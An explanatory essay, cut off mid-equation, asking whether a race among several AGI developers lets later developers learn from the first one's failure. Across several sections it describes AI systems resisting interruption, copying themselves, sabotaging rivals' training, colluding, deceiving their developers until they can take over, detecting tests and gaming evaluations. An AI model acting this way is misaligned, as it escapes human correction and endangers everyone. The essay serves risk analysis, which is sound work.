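# If several developers race to build AGI, does the first one's failure matter less?

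## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies in the United States and China are trying to build it. A race to AGI is multipolar when several developers or states are close enough that more than one is likely to get there. Much of the early writing on AI risk instead assumed that one project would arrive first and its system would improve itself until no rival could catch up. The outcome would then depend on whether that project had made its system safe. If developers are only months apart, the first might get it badly wrong, the others might see what happened, and the second or third attempt might go well. People who work on AI risk disagree about how likely that is, and about how reassuring it should be even if it is likely.

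Suppose developer A reaches AGI in March, with B four months behind and C seven. A trained its system in a hurry, and nobody at A intended or noticed the system's tendency to find ways to continue a long task when someone is about to interrupt it. A uses the system for A's own research and sells it to customers, and something goes seriously wrong. Will B and C do better when they reach AGI?

They might, but only if B and C are still able to build anything at all. Somebody also has to give them an accurate account of what happened at A. And B, with a product due in July, has to be willing to stop and change its system when it could be winning A's customers.

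### Leads, margins and advantages

AI capabilities do not all arrive together, so there may be no single day on which A "reaches AGI". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) described leading systems as "jagged": very good at some difficult tasks but poor at simpler ones, such as counting the objects in a picture. The details change with every release, but the unevenness remained in November 2026, when the commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what its user wanted. For safety, the more useful marker is often a particular dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended networks or doing AI research without help. The first mover is the developer that reaches AGI, or a given dangerous capability, before the others,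 and it need not be the same company for every capability.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead at the end of 2026, and all three released new flagship models within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Meta also ranks above the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of benchmark scores, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The leading Chinese developers are Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on the Artificial Analysis index, but Parekh's *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) puts Anthropic and OpenAI level on a different index, so who is "first" depends partly on which index is used.

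A lead is the time by which the front-runner is ahead of the next developer. The term is often used loosely. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a lead between the United States and China is supposed to cover, how large it is and how long it will last, and the same questions apply to companies. A lead can also be larger than outsiders can see. The research organisation Epoch AI dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* contains the objection that this probably understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months. Parekh's account of OpenAI's figures includes an unreleased model that already predicts text better than anything the company sells. If A's real lead is five months and its public lead is two, B may believe it has nearly caught up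 when it is still five months behind.

The safety margin is the testing, safeguards and delay that a developer accepts beyond what it needs to release a product. Anthropic, for example, recently put off the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve security and alignment (getting a system to behave in line with human values and intentions). According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer can spend six weeks on extra testing and stay in front only if its lead is longer than that.

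A decisive strategic advantage is much more than a lead. It means enough superiority for one actor, human or AI, to take control of the world if it tried. Bauschard complains that people who warn about losing the race tend to assert, without demonstrating, that a marginal advantage would lead to military domination. They usually have in mind recursive self-improvement, in which an AI does the research that produces a better AI, which then does the next round. How much a lead is worth then depends on how long a round takes. If a round takes three days, A completes about forty in the four months before B arrives, which could leave B hopelessly behind. If each round needs a new three-month training run, A completes only one, and B could be hardly behind at all.

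### How badly the first mover can fail

Mishandling means building, testing or releasing a system in a way that causes it to do serious harm or escape its developer's control. This covers a wide range of failures, and much disagreement about second chances comes from people picturing different ones.

A contained fault is at the mild end of the range. During an internal trial, A's system copies some of its files to a server it has no permission to use. A monitor raises the alarm, engineers shut the server down within the hour, and nobody outside the building is harmed. This is mishandling only in a weak sense, but a developer can learn from it with little harm done.

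Other harm is serious but recoverable. Suppose A releases its system with weak safeguards, and criminals use it to shut down hospital networks in several countries. Patients die and the repairs take months. The failure is recoverable because people can still withdraw the model, find the weakness and change course. If the event frightens developers or governments enough that it could change what they do, it is also a warning shot.

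An unrecoverable failure permanently removes people's ability to correct it. A's system might spread copies of itself through data centres around the world, sabotage the training runs at B and C, and take enough control of power grids and communications that nobody can switch it off. Human extinction would be one such failure, and a small group using a perfectly obedient AGI to seize power permanently would be another.

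The grade of a failure is often impossible to tell from its opening events, since an unauthorised copy on a server could be the beginning of any of the three. The grade also depends as much on the surroundings as on the fault. The same system might be unstoppable if nobody else has anything like it, but manageable if B and C have nearly equal systems to use against it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-directed AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that someone else has built carelessly. That may be right, but the defence would have to be ready by the time the attack came and free of the fault it was defending against.

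### The conditions of a second chance

For B and C to profit from A's failure, four things have to be true.

1. The failure is survivable.
2. The others find out about it.
3. They understand the cause.
4. They have the time and the motive to act on what they know.

A real second chance requires all of these conditions, so it is less likely than any one of them. Someone who gave each condition an 80% chance, assuming that the ones before it held, would put the probability of a real second chance at about 41%. The 80% is invented, but multiplying other probabilities below 100% would also give a lower combined figure. Someone can therefore think each condition is likely and still doubt that all of them will hold.

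Survivability has to come first, since nothing B knows will help if B no longer has working computers, or if there is no B.

Other developers may find it hard to learn of A's failure, because A has customers to keep and regulators to worry about, and some of the most serious trouble may come from a system that A has never sold. Mills (2026) reported that fear among staff at two developers in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Developers do learn from each other what works. ChinaTalk lists many ways Chinese companies pick up American progress, including training on the outputs of American models, buying the same training data later for less, reading blog posts, stealing secrets, and hearing ideas that spread from parties in San Francisco. But these are all ways of acquiring capabilities, and warnings may not spread by the same routes. A company that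 trains on a rival's outputs could conceivably pick up some of the rival's faults along with its skills. One remedy Amodei favours is the embedded evaluator, an outsider with nearly the access of an employee who can independently judge a company's safety practices.

Even if B hears that A's system evaded its controls, B's engineers cannot do much with that fact alone. They need to know whether the trouble came from the training data, the way A rewarded the system during training, the monitoring, or a manager who overrode a test result. B could run A's failed case as a test on its own system, but the system might pass for the wrong reason. Bengio and colleagues found that it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. B may also have the same problem already, because developers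 share methods, tools, suppliers and pressures. When the same fault appears at several developers for that reason, it is a correlated failure. If A's accident came from a technique that everyone uses, the lesson is more useful to B, but B is also closer to an accident of its own.

B might have four months to fix the problem but not want to use them, because A's customers have suddenly become available. Or it might want to fix the problem but lack the time, because C is close behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that commercial incentives spur a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts its precautions because the others do. He also believes in a race to the top, in which recruits and customers reward careful companies and the rest copy them. He is describing his own company's strategy, which is a reason to discount the claim somewhat. Still, Anthropic's shares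 rose by almost 16% on the day it announced its six-week delay. One day's trading proves very little, but investors did not obviously punish the caution.

Governments could supply a motive where the market doesn't. They face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. If they act too early, they may entrench ineffective rules, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed in the meantime. A failure at A would ease that dilemma for anyone regulating B, provided the failure wasn't itself the catastrophe.

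### Two questions that sound like one

Whether the first failure settles the outcome is a separate question from whether the world is safer with several developers in the race, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

The first is about decisiveness, meaning how much the chance of a final catastrophe depends on whether the first mover handled its system well. Write *x* for the chance of an unrecoverable failure, at any developer, if A mishandles its system, and *y* for the chance if A handles it well. Decisiveness is then *x* − *y*. (Strictly, the two cases should differ only in how A behaved. A world in which A is careless is probably one in which B is careless too, so a simple comparison of careless worlds with careful ones would exaggerate A's own influence.)

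The second is about total risk. If A mishandles its system with probability *m*, total risk is

*m* · *x* + (1 − *m*) · *y*.

Competition can reduce decisiveness in two ways. In the hopeful case, B and C learn from A's mistake, which lowers *x*. But *y* may also rise, because B can still ruin things after A has done everything right. The first mover matters less in that case too, and everybody is worse off.

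The hopeful argument also tends to treat *m* as fixed. Amodei objects to this way of thinking about AI risk, because he thinks the chance of disaster depends on how developers choose to build AI. If he is right, *m* can change with the conditions of the race. A developer whose rival is two weeks behind has a reason to cut its safety margin that a developer with a two-year lead lacks. A close race could therefore lower *x* while raising *m* and *y*, and which effect is larger is partly an empirical question. Even if the first failure matters less, it doesn't follow that we are safer, because our safety also depends on *m* and *y*.

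The answer also depends on what the race is compared with. Several developers might be safer than one reckless project with a long lead, but more dangerous than one careful project with the same lead. The race could also be compared with the same developers under some form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. An argument for many developers over one does not necessarily count against slowing them all down.

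### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

Nobody has observed a race to AGI from start to finish, so all the evidence is indirect. Conceptual argument can establish which conditions a second chance needs and catch mistakes such as confusing the two questions, but it cannot supply the probabilities. Measurements of leads help show whether B would have time, but they mostly concern public models and don't reveal motives. Game theory is more useful for studying motives, because a model can show how a developer's best choice of safety margin changes as rivals multiply or get closer, given assumptions about what winning and disaster are worth. Experiments can test whether people or language models play such games as the theory predicts, though a player who decides badly in a laboratory loses only a few points or dollars.

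The record of other industries shows whether competitors changed their practices after someone else's accident, and how long they took. But every accident in that record left people alive to investigate it, so the record is good evidence about learning and almost no evidence about whether a first failure with AGI would be survivable. The conduct of AI developers is more directly relevant and is evidence about motive, but much of the information comes from the companies themselves. The incidents of 2026 involved systems that people could still switch off, but they come closest to a direct test because one can check what rival developers learned, how quickly, and what they then did.

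## The argument for a second chance and the objections to it

The hopeful argument assumes that no single AI ends up in charge. Several developers build AGIs of roughly equal power within a few months of each other, and more follow as people build new ones and the existing ones design successors. Suppose the first has a serious flaw. It does some damage, but it is one powerful system among several, and its rivals are soon better, so its customers leave and its influence shrinks. Developers of later AGIs can learn from the failure and try something else. Being first then matters much less, for power as well as for safety. A developer that finishes four months after the first loses some market share, but the delay doesn't determine who runs the world.

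If the first AGI instead takes over and prevents anyone from building another (a "singleton" in writing on AI risk), A has to align it without having practised on a similar system. If A fails, B will have no chance to use its better method.

People rarely solve hard technical problems without trial and error, so several attempts would be a big advantage. The history of language models suggests that this holds for alignment too. Almost nobody in 2015 expected the most capable AI to look like GPT-4. If someone had asked alignment researchers then how to make GPT-4 behave well, without experiments on it or its predecessors, they would almost certainly have failed. Developers instead experimented on a series of weaker models and found methods that work reasonably well, though imperfectly. But all the failures along the way were survivable. The argument for a second chance depends on failures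 of much more capable systems being survivable too, which is true only under certain conditions.

### How the first AGI could win anyway

The argument for a second chance depends on rivals catching up before the first AGI gets through many rounds of self-improvement. Training a large model commonly takes three to six months, each further gain requires more computing power than the last, and new chips and power stations take months or years to arrive however clever the AI is. These delays give rivals time to catch up, provided that leads are short. But this assumes that AI progress will keep working roughly as it does now. A system that learned new skills on the job, as people do, or that rewrote the software around its own model, wouldn't have to wait for a training run to improve.

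An AGI far ahead of its rivals would still have to use its intelligence to gain control before they caught up. The quickest route is probably a cyberattack on the other developers. The AGI could wipe their computers, or slip small errors into their code that spoil the next training run and take months to find. A biological attack on the rivals' staff might take weeks or months to prepare. Winning elections, or making enough money to buy up the world's computing power, would probably take longer than the AGI's lead lasts.

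Much therefore depends on the balance between offence and defence. If defending is at least as easy as attacking, a large majority of well-behaved AIs can contain a rogue, much as a society contains its criminals without reforming all of them, but they may fail to contain even one bad AGI among a hundred if attacking is far easier. An AGI that could beat any one of its rivals might not beat all of them together, so rivals who see the danger coming have a reason to form an alliance early.

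By this reasoning, if a takeover by the first AGI would be bad, B benefits the world by staying close behind A, even with no hope of winning, because A's system then has less time to act. But staying close also gives both companies a reason to skimp on testing.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turned the contest into a simple model. They call it the polarity problem: given that at least one strategic, power-seeking AGI exists, how likely is it that a single AGI ends up shaping the future? In their model the first AGI wants to disable every potential rival, and the second starts preparing a defence as soon as it is able to. A single AGI prevails if

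attack time < lag + defence time.

The second AGI starts behind the first, so to defend itself it must prepare faster than the first prepares an attack, by at least the length of the lag. Suppose B's AGI is four months behind A's and needs a month to secure itself. A's AGI then wins if it can mount an attack within five months.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also add uncertainty to the model. With an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack that takes about 6 and a defence that takes about 3, a single winner is almost certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%. They provisionally lean towards thinking that attacks will be quicker than defences, at least when neither side has invested much. An attacker then needs to find only one weakness in a computer network, and a defender who has also found one has probably found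 a different one. Defence may gain the advantage once the defender has invested enough to find nearly all the weaknesses.

The simple model is probably too pessimistic about a close race, because it assumes that the second AGI does all the defending. B's security engineers and near-AGI systems could start work well before its own AGI was ready. But the model does show that whether a race is close depends on the speed of an attack. A four-month gap between companies is small by commercial standards but very large if an attack takes six days.

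### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they operate a system intelligent enough to kill everybody if it is misaligned. His examples include a system that can design self-replicating nanotechnology, get onto the internet without permission and pay an unsuspecting person to mix the ingredients, and one that can get onto the internet and build something smarter than itself on hacked computers. He doesn't claim that alignment is impossible in principle. He thinks people would find out which ideas work if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but nobody can retry after a failure that kills everyone.

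He accepts that developers can collect plenty of information from weaker systems, but he doubts that enough of it will carry over to dangerous ones. Developers can't let a system do lethal things and then penalise it, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour extends to unsafe ones. Some problems may not appear until a system is very capable, and others may come back after a patch seemed to fix them. He is particularly worried about a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If that problem appears about midway through the sequence of alignment problems, around half of them will first show up after systems have begun to hide things. An AI may also have no real opportunity to kill and replace its programmers until it is capable enough to succeed.

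Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain the same difficulty in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose you are thinking of making your colleague Bob dictator of your country, and you test him first by making him mock dictator of your town. Bob behaves very well, but the townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up, so you have learned little about what he would do with an army. Similarly, developers have to align an AI before it could defeat humanity, and the alignment has to last once it could.

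Yudkowsky takes little comfort from there being several developers. He supposes that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, and he treats this as a deadline. If A's system turns out well, A has only postponed the disaster until somebody less careful catches up, unless A uses its system to stop everyone else, which he calls a "pivotal act". In the notation of the previous section, he thinks *x* is close to 1 and expects *y* to be very high too without a pivotal act. On that view, whether A succeeds may matter as little as the hopeful argument claims, though the reason is that a later developer would cause the disaster anyway.

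Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky conflates two claims. Christiano accepts the first, that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but rejects the second, that developers can learn nothing about it beforehand from experiments and failures. For example, they can build small models of alignment failures, test tools for seeing what goes on inside an AI, and study deception in weak systems. They die if they fail to solve deception, but solving it lets them study the problems it was hiding.

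Christiano also expects a more gradual transition. Developers keep training their systems as the systems become more capable, so he sees no reason to expect a single leap from weak to overwhelming AI. He thinks that before any AI could defeat humanity with nanotechnology, other AIs would have either killed people by more ordinary means or greatly advanced human research, including alignment research. He doubts that a system would hide its capabilities for years, because training favours systems that do impressive things. He also thinks that well-aligned AIs would make a takeover harder because they would already be using the resources that a misaligned AI would need for explosive growth.

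Christiano seems right that tests on weak systems can be useful even if they can't prove that a strong one is safe. People sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising on parts of the problem where they can recover from mistakes. How much the lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones depends largely on whether the AI is working against its developers. An AI that isn't hiding anything may behave the same once it becomes able to take over, but if it is waiting for that chance, years of good behaviour are weak evidence that it is safe. Developers can try to test for this with fake opportunities to escape, but these have to be convincing, and models already distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to.

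Yudkowsky's argument also applies to what B can learn from A. If A's system fails and people are still around to investigate, that system either couldn't take over or didn't seriously try. Any lesson B learns from A is therefore the kind Yudkowsky distrusts. But if near-equal systems at B and C can contain A's, people can observe the failure of a more capable AI and survive it.

A close race might even provoke an early takeover attempt. If A's system expects B's to replace it within four months, it may attempt a takeover with a 10% chance of success because it won't get a better chance. B could learn a lot from a failed attempt, but there would be a one-in-ten risk that the takeover succeeds.

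### Which takeovers rivals can prevent

Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, makes Yudkowsky's idea more precise by tying it to decisive strategic advantage. A critical try arrives when AIs could take over if they tried, so that people's survival depends on what the AIs choose to do. Carlsmith describes four situations of this sort:

- Unilateral advantage: one AI agent could take over without help from any other AI.
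- Coordination advantage: a group of AI agents could take over together, and they are able to coordinate.
- Short-term correlation advantage: people would lose control if a group of AI agents all sought power within a short period, even without coordinating.
- Long-term correlation advantage: people would lose control if a group of AI agents did the same over a long period.

Having several developers helps most to stop one AI from gaining an advantage over everyone else. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to each one. But the number of developers can be a misleading guide to the number of agents. He counts copies of a model working towards the same goal as one agent. If A's system runs in nine-tenths of the world's data centres, B and C may do little to restrain it.

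A coordination advantage is harder to avoid, partly because people may help create one by trying to prevent a unilateral advantage. They may need a superintelligent AI in charge of security to stop a superintelligent hacker, and if they don't understand an AI's work, they may need another AI that does to check it. Each AI is then weaker than all the others combined, but together they may be stronger than humanity. The alliance that the hopeful argument relies on would consist largely of AIs, and those AIs could ally with A's system instead.

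AI systems might not be able to collude, since coordinating takes more than a shared interest. Carlsmith suggests denying AI agents the unmonitored channels they would need to plan together, and relying more on tools people can verify and on AI that isn't an agent. He thinks these measures could help with systems that are only somewhat superhuman, but doubts they would hold back much more intelligent ones. Having several developers might make collusion a little harder if their systems ended up with different goals, but that advantage shrinks if they all train on one another's outputs.

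Short-term correlation is the most difficult of the four for the hopeful argument. A war or a natural disaster could weaken the world enough to make seizing power attractive to many AIs at once, even if they had not communicated. One AI's attempt could have the same effect. Other AIs might join in for a share of the gains, or act quickly because they expected tighter controls if the first attempt failed. B's engineers would learn something from A's failure, but B's AI would see it too, and that could prompt it to make its own attempt before the engineers had finished studying the logs.

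With more time between failures, people can notice the first one and correct it before the next begins. Carlsmith therefore considers a long-term correlation advantage easier to avoid than a short-term one. Two AI escapes six months apart are much more manageable than two in the same week. In the polarity model, however, a longer lag between A and B gives A's AGI more time to attack as well as giving B more time to learn. The argument for a second chance works best if the lag is long enough for B to change its own system but too short for A's to win.

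Competition could also erode alignment slowly, without a dramatic takeover attempt. AIs that spend some of their effort helping people may grow more slowly than AIs that spend everything on growth. Suppose, for illustration, that aligned AIs control 90% of all AI resources and put a fifth of their effort into helping people. If the other AIs double their resources every year while the aligned ones grow by only 80%, the aligned AIs lose their majority after about 21 years. Laws or alliances might prevent this, and AIs could find it profitable to keep people happy. But a well-handled start doesn't guarantee a good outcome if the competition continues. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay goes further, suggesting that people might already have lost meaningful control before any AI, or group of AIs, could take it by force.

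### Ten AGIs can share one mistake

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a thought experiment in favour of having many AGIs. They suppose that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of getting an aligned one. If a large population of them survives, about a tenth will be aligned, and humanity will almost certainly have some powerful advocates. These advocates might be enough to protect people, particularly as part of a coalition, just as small states can gain influence by allying with larger ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that many superintelligences are safer than one, but they admit that frequent wars between AIs could change this conclusion, because people might die as bystanders.

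The example relies on large numbers, but a race between AI companies involves only a few developers. If three developers each build one AGI, and each AGI has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, there is a 73% chance that none of them is. Even with twenty developers, the chance is 12%. Humanity would also need the aligned minority to be strong enough to help, and the 10% figure doesn't measure that.

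The example also works only if the chances are independent. If all the developers use the same method, and it either works or doesn't, then a thousand AGIs have a 10% chance of all being aligned and a 90% chance of none being aligned, which is no better than having one. More developers therefore improve the odds only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

B can learn more from A's accident if their systems share a fault, but the accident also means that B's own system is probably riskier than B thought. Suppose B estimated a 30% chance of mishandling its AGI, then found that A's disaster came from a training method they both use and raised the estimate to 60%. If B's repairs halve that risk, B is back at the 30% it estimated before the accident.

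### Will anyone draw the right lesson?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would make good use of a warning shot even if they got one. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another part of their supplement, they compare AI developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury is poisoning them. The engineers who investigated the Apollo 1 fire understood their spacecraft well enough to trace the fire's probable cause and redesign the craft. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, AI developers instead retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. Their example is sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users, which continued for months after widely reported cases in which it contributed to psychosis and suicide.

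There is a strong objection to the third condition of a second chance, that the other developers understand the cause of the failure. B can copy A's patch without understanding the fault. A patch that removes most of the symptoms may make things worse, because the developer can go back to selling the product while the remaining misbehaviour is harder to spot. People could waste a series of second chances this way. However, they don't always need a full explanation to prevent a repeat. If A's system escaped through a particular opening in its network, B can close the same opening in its own network without a theory of how such systems think.

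Warning shots may also be too ambiguous to change anyone's behaviour. By August 2025, AIs had already lied, cheated on coding problems and tried to escape from test environments, and Yudkowsky and Soares thought the world had mostly shrugged. The attempts were rare, happened in artificial experiments and may have been role-play, so they were easy to explain away, and developers have a financial reason to do that. Danger also doesn't grow in proportion to capability, so an AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. "A collective shrug" is too strong a description by the end of 2026, with Anthropic delaying its training for at least six weeks over safety, but a delay of that length falls well short of solving the problem.

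Even after an obvious disaster, developers might draw the wrong lesson and race faster. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence wouldn't make a clumsy mistake that lets people switch it off in time, so any warning shot will almost certainly come from a much weaker AI. They imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating biological weapon. The developers might respond that the real danger is AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the developers might say that the model was too stupid to notice and that the remedy is a smarter one.

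Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID as their historical example. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about laboratory leaks and about gain-of-function research, some of which makes viruses more lethal or more infectious. Nobody has settled whether a laboratory leak started the pandemic, and Yudkowsky and Soares take no side. They think even a small chance of a leak should have been enough for governments to ban the riskiest research. Yet in August 2025 that research continued largely without restriction around the world, although the United States appeared inclined to end public funding for it. They suspect that the political quarrel over the pandemic's origin has made a ban harder to achieve. A dispute about whether A's AGI had caused some disaster could obstruct a ban in the same way.

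COVID also made Christiano less confident that humanity would rise to such a challenge, although he is much more hopeful than Yudkowsky about the science. He thinks developers will probably be able to make valuable AI products without solving alignment, so the market won't force them to solve it in time. He also thinks an AI catastrophe has a good chance of being an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for resistance. He and Yudkowsky may therefore agree more than their argument over the first critical try suggests. Even if the technical lessons are there for B to learn, B may not act on them.

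Shocks do sometimes produce drastic action. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some American officials already wanted to do this and used the attacks as an opportunity. They think an AI accident could likewise lead to a ban on superintelligence research, even if the AI involved was fairly stupid, but only if people in several governments had prepared for it. They recommend acting before an accident, both because this preparation is needed and because a clear accident may never happen.

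### A worked example

Some invented numbers help to show how these arguments fit together. Suppose that A and then B each build one AGI. Each has a probability *p* of mishandling it, which takes the place of *m* in the previous section. A share *u* of failures is unrecoverable. If A fails and people recover, B learns enough to halve its own chance of mishandling. The chance of an unrecoverable failure at either developer is then

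*x* = *u* + (1 − *u*) · (*p*/2) · *u*, if A mishandles its system, and

*y* = *p* · *u*, if A handles it well.

With *p* at 0.3 and *u* at 0.5, *x* is 0.54 and *y* is 0.15, so decisiveness is 0.39. Total risk is 0.3 · 0.54 + 0.7 · 0.15, or about 27%. The same calculation with other values gives:

| *p* | *u* | *x* | *y* | Decisiveness | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 27% |
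| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.015 | 0.04 | 2.8% |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.061 | 0.023 | 0.04 | 4.0% |

If only one failure in twenty is unrecoverable, A's conduct matters far less and the world is far safer, much as the hopeful argument says. But if racing makes both developers more careless and raises *p* to 0.45, decisiveness hardly changes while total risk rises by more than two-fifths. Someone who looked only at whether the first failure decided the outcome would miss that increase.

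Learning from A's failure lowers B's risk but reduces the total risk surprisingly little. With *p* at 0.3 and *u* at 0.05, the total risk would be 3.0% if B learned nothing and 2.55% if B learned enough that it couldn't fail. The lesson helps only if A fails and everyone survives, so it doesn't reduce the chance that A's failure is fatal or that B fails after A succeeds. Adding more developers would create more chances to use the lesson, but also more chances to fail.

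A second try also doesn't require a second developer. A company with no rivals can build one AGI, learn from what goes wrong and build another. If *p*, *u* and the amount of learning are the same, its total risk is the same as that of A and B. Having several developers therefore helps only if it improves at least one of those three things.

A sole developer might well do better on two of them. It has no rival to hurry it, and its engineers can read their own logs without waiting for a competitor to publish. But it might also grow complacent or avoid examining its own mistakes closely. Suppose its *p* is 0.2, it cuts this to 0.05 after a recoverable failure, and *u* is still 0.05. Its total risk is then 1.8%, less than half the racing pair's 4.0%. But without rivals, there may be no other AI strong enough to contain a failure. If that raises *u* to 0.2, the sole developer's total risk is 7.4%,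 and the racing pair is safer. The two arrangements are about equally dangerous when *u* is 0.11 for the sole developer and 0.05 for the pair. So even when the other figures favour the sole developer, the race is safer if rivals make an unrecoverable failure less than half as likely.

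## How long a leading developer stays ahead

Rivals can contain the leading developer's failure, or learn from it, only if they are close behind when it happens. How close they are depends on how long the developer's lead is and how fast AI is improving.

Suppose that some measure of capability doubles at regular intervals, and that B goes through the same doublings as A, only later. A's capability divided by B's is then

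2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

An eight-week lead makes a developer's AI about 1.4 times as capable as a rival's if capability doubles every 17 weeks, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every two weeks.

The bigger A's lead, the less B's engineers and AIs can probably do about a dangerous system at A. Nobody knows how big a lead that system would need to take over, and a factor of 16 on some measure doesn't make a takeover 16 times as likely. Faster progress also makes the lessons of a failure go out of date sooner. If A's AGI fails and B needs eight weeks to work out why, A's surviving systems will by then have improved by a factor of 1.4 in the slow case and 16 in the fast one.

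### Kokotajlo's argument and the mistake he found in it

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) put the chance that one project or one AI would become able to take over the world at 30% or more. He gave this estimate while accepting, for the sake of argument, Christiano's expectation that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He was disagreeing with people who thought gradual progress made a runaway winner very unlikely because other projects would always be only slightly behind.

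His evidence was mostly military. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade, and he thought the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. He suggested that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead should be enough when everything moves 10 times faster, and a lead of just under four months should be enough when everything moves 100 times faster.

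No country ever got 30 years ahead of the others. England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could do better, because a company leaks much less than a whole economy. He expected spying to become only a little quicker, since people and institutions would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its bomb four years after the United States. An AI company also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive. DeepMind had gone years without making a profit while its parent company covered the losses. The leading company could use everything others published while keeping its own discoveries secret, so it could pull ahead of each rival without inventing more than the rest of the world combined.

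He imagined a company with a one-year lead that shrinks to six months as its secrets leak. At 10 to 100 times the industrial-era pace, six months would bring 5 to 50 years' worth of progress, not the 15 to 150 he wrote. The company would therefore pass his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

A few months later Kokotajlo noticed a much bigger problem, which he explained in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose developer A knows ten useful things that developer B doesn't, and B learns ten new things a month, so A is a month ahead. Then research speeds up everywhere and B learns 100 things a month, mostly from published work. Even if A's stock of secrets has grown to 15, B now needs less than five days to learn that many.

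If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the leader stays the same amount of time ahead, because the next developer repeats its progress after a fixed delay. Kokotajlo compares this to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart, even though the distance between them grows as they accelerate. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public work, its lead in time shrinks dramatically as progress speeds up. Keeping a three-year lead would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

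In the formula above, if the doubling time falls from 17 weeks to two and B stays eight weeks behind, A's advantage rises from 1.4 to 16. But if B's delay shrinks in the same proportion, to just under a week, A's advantage stays at 1.4. So faster progress helps A pull away only to the extent that A keeps the benefits of the speed-up to itself.

Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that when many projects contribute to progress, a strong automatic force works against any one of them getting a decisive advantage. He still thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single company that advantage. He also thought that leaks and spying would not keep up with AI research, which probably makes a decisive advantage more likely this time than in earlier technological revolutions.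 Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but did not agree that a company might. Kokotajlo was imagining a company that takes over a government from the inside, through lobbying, activism and perhaps some skulduggery, after its own AIs have taken over the company.

### A model of leads that feed themselves

A lead lasts if it reinforces itself faster than it erodes. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, models this mathematically, using a leading and a following economy instead of two companies. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use, the hardware available to run AI and, in some versions, other capital. The leader has a "decisive economic advantage" if the gaps widen by themselves and nothing the follower can feasibly do will restore the balance in time to matter.

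Several feedback loops widen the gaps between developers. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. The extra income pays for more hardware, which allows still wider use. AI may also speed up AI research directly. The gaps can narrow when followers imitate the leader, when the leader's own market fills up, or when shortages of chips or electricity limit how much AI the leader can use.

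If hardware is plentiful, two equations are enough to show whether a lead grows. Let *Q* be the gap in quality and *R* the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale. Once the leader's initial head start is over,

rate of change of *Q* = *a* · *Q* + *b* · *R*

rate of change of *R* = *c* · *Q* + *d* · *R*.

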